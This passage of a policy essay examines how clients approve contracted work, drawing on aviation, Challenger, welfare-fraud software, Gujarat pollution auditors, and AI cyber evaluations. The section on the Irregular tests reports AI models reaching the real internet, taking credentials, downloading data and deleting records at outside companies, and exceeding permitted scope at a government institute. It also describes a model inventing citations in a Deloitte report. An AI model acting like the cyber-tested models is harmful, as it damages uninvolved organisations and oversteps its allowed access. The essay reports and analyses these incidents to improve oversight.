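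The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser in one activation, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.

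The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. MCAS also brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing another 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) records.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2013 plan by Boeing employees to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing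 employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

The main weakness of delegating to employees is that they know things the regulator doesn't, and it benefits only if they pass the information on. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House report came from one party's staff, but the Transportation Department's Inspector General (DOT OIG) also criticised the FAA's oversight in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

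The Inspector General's audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA still had an incomplete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. An approving body can therefore complete every step and not know what it has approved, particularly if the operator decides how to describe a change.

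Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). Few firms would risk that much to avoid some pilot training if they expected to be caught, but it took two crashes to expose what Boeing had withheld.

Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers to these employees, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also itself examine the assumptions behind novel or critical design features before delegating the related findings. These changes address the right problem by giving the FAA more ways to learn what Boeing knows. Two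 months later, the Inspector General still thought that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

A regulator that runs its own tests can still be influenced by the manufacturer. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. The benefits agency would have a similar problem if it ran its own test claims through the fraud system while the integrator's engineers advised on which claims to use.

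The FAA has since let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. These confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternating weeks, and over eight months the FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. Boeing resumed issuing all of these certificates on 20 July 2026, and the FAA promised to continue its audits and inspections. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years in May 2025.

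The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment, and most regulators restore a power with less evidence. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they had good reason to be careful. The comparison also measured how well Boeing built each aircraft, whereas the dangerous MCAS software was a design flaw that even a perfectly built 737 MAX would have had in 2018.

Production faults can still occur when the government issues the final certificate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, even though the FAA itself had been issuing the final certificate for every MAX since 2019. An inspector at the end of the line can't easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall, so the FAA has a fair argument for moving its inspectors to earlier stages of production.

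### Challenger

Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, at first gave NASA the right advice. The rockets' joints relied on rubber O-rings to contain hot gas. On the evening before the launch of 28 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The company recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

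NASA's managers pushed back hard in a conference call, according to NPR's *40 years after Challenger*. They had already delayed the launch five times, and the engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager on the call, told NPR this was an unachievable burden of proof. The engineers were saying that the risk had increased significantly, which is much easier to support.

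Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and returned with a recommendation to launch. The engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled, in an account the Online Ethics Center uses as a teaching case, that NASA promptly accepted and asked for a signed copy. According to the same case, the managers feared that NASA would stop using Thiokol as its only booster supplier. The next morning a joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

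The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice against launching to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

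A customer who argues with every refusal makes the contractor's approval less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 planned NASA launches are dangerous, and that the contractor's engineers object to eight of those and to four of the 90 safe ones. If NASA accepts every objection, 88 launches go ahead and two of them (about 2%) are dangerous. If NASA pressures the contractor into dropping three-quarters of the objections in each group, 97 go ahead and eight (about 8%) are dangerous. That is only slightly better than the 10% risk with no engineering advice.

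NASA had good reason to question the advice. The engineers had little data on cold launches, an O-ring had also leaked on a fairly warm day, and a customer who never challenges a contractor's caution will pay for many needless delays. NASA's mistake was to demand proof of danger. Had its managers asked Thiokol to show that the joint was safe below 53°F, the company could not have done so, and the launch would have waited for warmer weather.

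The approval process had been losing information for years before that call. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and eventually accepted it as a risk of flying. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters, had imposed launch constraints because of O-ring erosion and then waived them. Jesse Moore, who headed the flight readiness review, did not know about the constraints or the waivers, and neither appeared in the review's paperwork. M-25-21 has a better rule for waivers, since only the Chief AI Officer can grant them, and the officer must report each one to OMB.

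A benefits agency could make a similar mistake without anyone applying open pressure. Suppose the integrator's testers report that the system produces too many wrong flags, the programme head asks them to look again, and a week later the integrator submits a more favourable report. The second report may be correct, but the senior official should receive both, along with the reason for the change and the names of any testers who still disagree. The contract could require the integrator to send its initial findings to the agency's reviewer and the programme head at the same time.

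### The defence of delegation

Regulators delegate mostly because they can't do all the work themselves. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate that taking over everything manufacturers' employees did for the agency would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. Even with the money, the FAA would need to recruit many of the new engineers from the firms it regulates, and their knowledge of the latest designs would go out of date after they left those firms.

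The FAA had also delegated some certification work for decades while flying became much safer. Between February 2009 and the Lion Air crash, accidents aboard large US passenger airlines killed one passenger. Even the Inspector General's audit began by acknowledging the FAA's excellent safety record. That record is a serious argument for delegation, but better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to it, and nobody knows what it would have been if the FAA had done more of the work itself. The record does show that delegation is compatible with a very low accident rate.

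The case for delegation is strongest for routine work. An employee who checks wing ribs against a drawing needs little independence, because the FAA can repeat the measurement and will probably get the same answer. The case is weaker for a new system whose dangers depend on how people respond to it. The regulator most needs to form its own view of such a system, but that is also where it is least able to. Congress made roughly this distinction in 2020 when it limited the delegation of novel and critical features.

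The ministry could have used BAE's Nimrod analysis safely if its staff had read it, and NASA would have done better on Challenger by relying on Thiokol's engineers than by arguing with them. So these cases aren't really arguments against relying on a contractor's expertise either. An approving body has to depend on the operator's knowledge, but it can avoid depending on the operator's summary of that knowledge or the conclusion the operator draws from it.

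### What carries over to AI

The official at the benefits agency could repeat the Nimrod failure almost exactly. Suppose the integrator's report lists 60 known weaknesses, 24 of them still open, the same 40% that BAE left open. The official reads a two-page summary that describes the testing as complete. The agency's reviewer assumes that the integrator would have mentioned anything serious, and the official assumes that the reviewer checked. The contract could require the number of open items on the first page, and the reviewer could record which documents they had read, neither of which would take much effort.

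Like the FAA, the agency also faces a risk from changes. A model developer can describe an update as an improvement to an existing feature, much as Boeing planned to present MCAS, and the integrator may repeat that description in good faith.

Contracted AI work lacks the settled standards that aviation has. When Boeing's employees act for the FAA, they compare a design with written rules. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. There is no equivalent figure for wrongly delayed benefit payments, and no settled method for predicting how a language model will handle claims unlike those in its tests. If the agency let the integrator's staff decide whether the fraud system was safe enough, those staff would also have to decide what "safe enough" meant. Deciding what "safe enough"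 means is the risk acceptance, so delegation in the FAA's style would give the contractor more authority in AI than it does in aviation.

Approvers of AI systems also lack the reassurance of a long safety record. Investigators examine almost every airline crash, and the public hears about it. A claimant who waits six weeks for money may never learn that a model caused the delay, so a fraud-detection system could harm thousands of people while appearing to have no accidents. Aircraft designs also tend to stay in service for decades, while a developer may replace its model within months. Thirty years of flying misled the people responsible for the Nimrod, so six months without reported problems in an earlier version of a model is very weak evidence that the current version is safe.

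An agency buying AI has an easier job than the FAA in one respect, because rerunning its test claims after an update hurts nobody. It could improve on the FAA's alternating weeks by having the integrator and the agency's reviewers assess the same version separately for a few months. If they regularly agreed, the agency might reasonably leave minor updates to the integrator and review the larger ones itself. Even when they agreed, both groups could have missed faults that neither knew how to look for, so the claims office would still have to count the overturned flags.

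## Contracted AI work with no effective approval from outside

The officials who approved the Nimrod and the 737 MAX at least knew that the decision was theirs. Contracted work can also go ahead without anyone outside the contractor deciding whether it should, often because the client assumes that the contractor has checked and the contractor assumes that the client has. Both assumptions can be reasonable, since the client hired a specialist so that it wouldn't have to check everything, and the contractor is following the client's instructions.

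Sharing a check between two parties can make it less reliable than giving it to one. Suppose a check catches a fault nine times in ten. If one party always performs it, the fault gets through 10% of the time. Now suppose two parties each perform it only half the time, because each expects the other to do it. Each then misses the fault 55% of the time, and both miss it about 30% of the time.

### Safety tests that reached real companies

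AI developers hire the security firm Irregular to test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks, usually before release. Irregular builds a simulated company network and asks the model to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The client supplies the model without some of the safeguards that normally block such work, so that the test measures what the model can do. Removing them is sensible, but the safety of everyone outside the test then depends heavily on the simulated network being sealed off from the internet.

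Four clients contracted AI work that had no effective approval from outside. Anthropic disclosed the problem first, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI, Meta and Google followed.

| Client | Outsiders its models reached | How the client learned | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | Its own review, from 23 July | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September |
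| OpenAI | One website's owner | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One organisation | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | It learned in late July | 18 September |

The numbers can't simply be added up to give a total of victims, because the same victim may appear in more than one row. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company in one of its scenarios shared a name with a real internet domain, and that models from several clients attacked that domain.

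Authority over the tests was divided. Irregular chose the scenarios and built the environment. Anthropic removed the safeguards and told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither knew until July. Anthropic could also stop the work, and it halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

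Meta blamed its contractor, attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular probably did leave the connection open, and it says that it made access available unintentionally. But Meta had supplied the model, and a client that hands over a model with reduced safeguards can reasonably be expected to ask for proof that the network is sealed. Anthropic accepted more responsibility. It thought that both companies should have validated the internet connections and monitored the runs more carefully, and it promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

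Neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's names a person who looked at the finished environment and accepted the risk of running the tests in it. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking who at Meta may approve running a model with fewer cyber refusals, whether the teams had followed the company's internal approval procedures, and whether anyone at Meta had watched the tests live. She asked for answers by 7 September.

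### Why nobody noticed for months

The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. One reason is that models seldom used the open connection to attack anyone. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular adds that attacks on real systems usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use when the model is supposed to be attacking something.

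That is a good defence of the people reading the logs but not of the missing check, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it. An engineer would probably have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside website before the first run. The client could have done this, or asked the contractor to do it and send the result.

Time pressure may have made the check easier to skip. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. The client sets the release date, though, so it can allow another day. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, according to Anthropic's September assessment, so there was time for someone to intervene.

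The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, had a different problem in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access but, according to OpenAI (2026), hadn't clearly told them how they could use it, and models from two developers went beyond what was permitted. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The decision to allow access evidently hadn't covered everything the models might do with it, but monitoring limited the consequences.

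### Who told whom, and who paid

After Anthropic found the fault, the news reached other companies sooner than it reached the public. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular published its own account later that month, saying it followed public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Google confirmed its incidents in September, after press reports, and Irregular then acknowledged that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

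Google judged that it didn't need to disclose the incidents publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the model stopped by itself in all three cases, that the companies suffered no harm, and that Google made sure they knew. This is a fair argument against public disclosure as far as the three companies are concerned, but other organisations that were considering Irregular, or relying on its results, also had a use for the information. Confidentiality between a contractor and each client makes a shared fault look like several unrelated ones, and Constantin points out that the press had reported it that way for months.

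The main losses fell on organisations that had no contract with anyone involved. In the worst of Anthropic's first three cases, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, software the model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything. A developer and a tester can agree by contract to divide the cost between them, but that doesn't give them the consent of a company neither has heard of. An approving body therefore has a strong reason to think about outsiders before a test begins.

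### The conditions for resuming

Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and kept the external ones on hold for longer. By 31 August both had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
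- The partner has the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and confirms that the exercise can be solved.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor follows each run live. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

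If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner jointly decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. This brings Anthropic, the client, back into the riskiest decision. For ordinary tests, though, the partner does the verification and also commits to having done it, which is close to self-certification. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic will confirm that partners keep this commitment. Requiring the connection test's result before each evaluation would take very little effort.

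Irregular has also disabled the scenario and expanded human review of what models do. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time, and it intends to agree more clearly with customers on each exercise's setup and assumptions. This last change addresses the misunderstanding most directly, and it is surprising that two specialist companies needed an incident to prompt it.

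The companies' accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular focuses on one incident in its post and attributes most of the issues to internet access controls in general, so both accounts may be accurate about different parts of the problem. The difference still matters to a client because withdrawing one scenario fixes a bad name, but an access fault that affects several scenarios calls for checking all of them.

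Anthropic's first review was also incomplete because it missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing evidence for METR had therefore exposed a gap in the company's own review before METR reached any conclusions. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

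Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. A client that receives a contractor's first explanation within a week should treat it as provisional, and should treat its own early explanation the same way. Congressman Greg Casar had complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic did not fully answer several of his questions, including whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. More incidents later came to light.

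### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Australian case involved far less danger and a much more ordinary product. In late 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, didn't mention that Deloitte had used generative AI.

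Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but did not publicly attribute the errors to the model. But language models are well known for inventing references, so the model is the likely source.

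The department was the approving body in that it could accept the report, send it back or decline to publish it. It accepted the report, and an outsider found the errors by reading it. Checking that every cited work exists is tedious, but a junior employee can do it in a day or two without knowing anything about welfare law or AI. Deloitte should have done this before delivery, and the department could have checked a sample of 20 references afterwards.

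According to the disclosure, the department held the licence for the tool, which ran in the department's own cloud account. So the department as an organisation could have known about the AI use, even if the people who received the report did not. Permission to use a tool is also much narrower than acceptance of its output. An IT team that approves a model because it keeps data secure has not considered whether the model invents court judgments.

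Deloitte refunded the final instalment, about A$98,000, so the government paid roughly A$340,000. The department maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review concerned the department's computer system and did not depend on academic literature. But Rudge observed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. His objection is serious because a client pays for advice that follows from evidence, not for advice with evidence found afterwards to support it.

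Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had already published model contract clauses that let government buyers control how suppliers use AI in providing services. These clauses protect a department only if it includes them in the contract and then asks what the supplier did. For a consultancy report, a useful clause would require the supplier to disclose its use of AI at delivery and name the person who checked the references. The American contract clause described earlier would usually not cover a case like this one, because it generally excludes AI that a contractor uses internally.

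### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's case is older, and the client caused more of the problem. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost more than $40 million. FAST Enterprises built the main system, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. MiDAS followed programmed rules and was much simpler than a modern language model.

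MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply in time, or gave certain answers, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

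The vendors supplied the software, but the agency had authority over the process and let the software make the fraud findings. The appeal is understandable, since having employees read every file is slow and expensive, and real fraud also costs money. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after nearly two years.

When the agency first reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review later covered both kinds of case:

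| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made entirely by MiDAS | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Made with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

Removing human review did great damage, but employees took part in the cases in the second row and were still wrong nearly half the time. The agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so the table can't show how much difference the employees made, but it does show that their involvement was far from enough to prevent errors. An employee who receives a case already marked as probable fraud, with an unanswered questionnaire attached, has little evidence for questioning the system's conclusion.

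Claimants bore the loss first. Some lost wages and tax refunds to pay for fraud they hadn't committed, and a later refund can't undo an eviction or a bankruptcy. The agency eventually repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state then settled for $20 million. Under a 2017 change to Michigan law, the agency can no longer find fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently. This is the right rule, although the 44% error rate suggests that the agency also needs to check how accurate those decisions are.

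### Where approval failed in each case

Michigan had approved MiDAS as a system, but nobody had to approve the accusation against a particular person, which was where approval mattered most. An official can reasonably accept the risk of using software to refer cases to an investigator, but needs very good evidence about its error rate to accept its conclusions in advance for tens of thousands of people. A trial on a few hundred old cases could have provided some of that evidence before the launch.

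In Australia the approval was nominal. The department could have found the false references from the report alone, without better access to the model or a technical evaluation. But knowing that Deloitte had used AI would have given the department a reason to look.

Irregular's clients are harder to classify. They gave a kind of approval by sending a model and letting the tests run, but they believed the test was sealed when it was connected to the internet. I would call that approval without the facts if a named person had decided based on the description, and missing approval if nobody had. Anthropic's account only partly supports the first reading, because it describes what both companies believed but doesn't identify who decided. Either way, a more cautious official reading the same description would probably have let the tests proceed.

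The benefits agency could guard against all three failures by naming the people responsible for each condition of its approval. If the official approves the fraud system on the condition that it can't stop a payment by itself, the contract should name the integrator employee who confirms this and the agency employee who tests it. The agency's tester could submit a flagged test claim to the live system and check whether the payment stops.

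## Outside assessors and who chooses and pays them

An agency with nobody to submit that test claim can have an outside assessor do it. In most markets, though, the operator picks and hires the assessor, so it keeps much of the freedom it would have under self-certification.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the fraud system fails a requirement, and each of four assessors would miss the failure one time in five. If the agency picks one of them, the system has a 20% chance of passing. If the integrator asks all four for a preliminary opinion and hires one that sounds satisfied, the chance rises to about 59%, assuming their mistakes are independent. The senior official receives one favourable report and never learns what the other assessors thought.

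Once the work starts, payment also gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. It may lose next year's fee if its report is harsh, and it risks very little by being lenient unless somebody checks.

### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

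The system's rules sensibly limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

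The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
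- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the old and new systems.

| Second-year comparison | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
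| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The second and third rows show that auditors under the old system produced these reports by writing down a figure just below the limit, which made the plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. They still did this under the new system, but much less.

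The reform changed how existing auditors behaved. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The reform's measured effect therefore can't be explained only by better auditors signing up for the better-paid work.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it was concentrated in the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator, which seldom punished small violations severely but usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers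 capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks only as a package. They had too few plants to test each one alone, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve if plants still chose their auditors. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution at the treated plants jumped at that point. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

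There is a good case that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. A better-paid auditor can still invent readings if nobody repeats them. Back-checks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A randomly chosen auditor can't do the work for half of what it costs. A government that adopts only the cheapest part, probably a list of approved assessors, can't claim that the Gujarat result supports it, because Gujarat already had a list of approved auditors.

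The result is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading, and the law sets the limit. The benefits agency can come close to this by rerunning 10,000 stored claims on the same version of the model. But two competent assessors may disagree about what to measure for a question such as whether a model would help someone attack a computer network. Back-checking can then show that they disagree, but not who is right.

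The reform also dealt mainly with dishonesty. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure soot and often chose not to. Even honest AI assessors will sometimes miss a fault because nobody yet knows how to find it, and changing who pays them won't fix that. Finally, the better reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could shut a plant. Accurate reports about AI will change less if they go to someone who can't stop the work.

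Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that auditors might have begun colluding with the people who checked them if the experiment had lasted longer. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to AI, since an assessor may need weeks to understand how the fraud system matches claimants to addresses.

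### FedRAMP and the vendor's assessor

The US government has relied on vendor-paid assessors for more than a decade in the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs. A company that wants to sell cloud computing to federal agencies hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service against federal security requirements and writes a report. An agency official reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the security risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence for their own decisions.

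A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence that vendors can produce repeatedly. This should make certificates less likely to describe an outdated version of a system. Vendors can also apply without first finding an agency to sponsor them. But they still choose and pay their assessors, and the vendors' own systems generate more of the evidence.

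FedRAMP does better than Gujarat's old system in one respect, because a government official makes the decision and can ask questions. But it doesn't assign assessors at random or pay them from a central fund, and reuse makes this more serious. If 20 agencies rely on one lenient report, 20 officials have accepted a risk that none of them understood. Reuse would also make central payment easier to afford, since the 20 agencies could split the cost.

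Audits of the programme point to other weaknesses. In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services. In 2024 it reported that estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The two findings may well be connected, because an expensive check gives busy officials a reason to skip it.

### Conflict-of-interest rules when the agency hires

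If the benefits agency hires the assessor itself, the FAR's rules on organisational conflicts of interest apply. The codified version, in subpart 9.5, tells contracting officers to look for such conflicts early and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before they award a contract. Lawyers usually sort them into three kinds:

- Impaired objectivity: the firm would be judging its own work, or work in which it has a financial stake.
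- Biased ground rules: the firm helped to write the requirements and could tilt them towards itself.
- Unequal access to information: the firm learned something from one government contract that gives it an unfair advantage in competing for another.

An assessor has the first kind of conflict if it also sells the integrator advice on passing assessments. It has the second if it helped the agency define a suspect claim and then bids to build the next fraud system. The FAR restricts both. For example, a firm can't evaluate its own products for the government without proper safeguards.

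The rules allow for judgment, which can become a loophole. A firm may propose to have separate employees do the assessing and the advising, and a contracting officer with too few bidders will be tempted to accept. This keeps each team from seeing the other's documents, but both still work for a company that wants the integrator's business. An agency head or designee can also waive a rule in writing if applying it wouldn't serve the government's interest.

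More importantly, these rules address firms that contract with the government and do much less to constrain an assessor that the integrator hires and pays. A federal agency that wants the rules' protection should therefore hire the assessor directly or write equivalent limits into the integrator's contract.

### Access, back-checks and liability

An independent assessor who can't see the system isn't much use. Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since a stolen model can be worth a lot of money and a detailed account of its weaknesses can help an attacker. But these are stronger reasons not to publish an assessor's report than to deny the assessor access. An assessor can work on the developer's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusions. For the fraud system, the assessor mostly needs to submit claims and read the flags, which doesn't reveal how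 the developer built the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). Free access helps small research groups that could not afford to pay for it, but it leaves open who picks the evaluators.

Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI vendor could similarly give the assessor a different version, or more careful settings, than its customers get. Mixing test claims in with live ones also guards against this.

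Back-checks need somebody competent to repeat the work, but only a small share of it has to be repeated. If an assessor falsified five reports and the agency rechecked a random 20% of all reports, it would have about a two-in-three chance of rechecking at least one false report. The agency also needs test data that assessors and vendors haven't seen. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme won't help with benefit claims soon. Agencies could still copy its method.

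Liability is the least developed of these choices. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has suggested that healthy independent evaluation may depend partly on exposure to liability, perhaps including auditors' liability. At present, an assessor that charges $60,000 and overlooks a fault that costs claimants $3 million may lose a client and little else. Making assessors pay the whole loss would probably drive most of them out of the market, or at least away from difficult systems. A narrower rule would hold assessors liable for claiming checks they didn't make, but not for missing something that a competent assessor could miss. That rule would have covered QinetiQ when it signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports.

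### State bills on AI audits

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule means a developer can't skip the audit in a bad year. But a developer that replaces its model every four months will release three versions between audits. A schedule also doesn't make an auditor independent if the developer still hires them.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers that failed could still have sold their models, but without that defence.

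That reward makes the choice of certifier very important. If several designated bodies compete for developers' fees, the most lenient one can offer the same legal protection for less trouble. Gujarat's auditors competed this way, and the state would make such leniency more valuable by attaching a legal defence to the certificate. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation, but would first need to discover that its certificates were wrong, and back-checks are the obvious way to find out.

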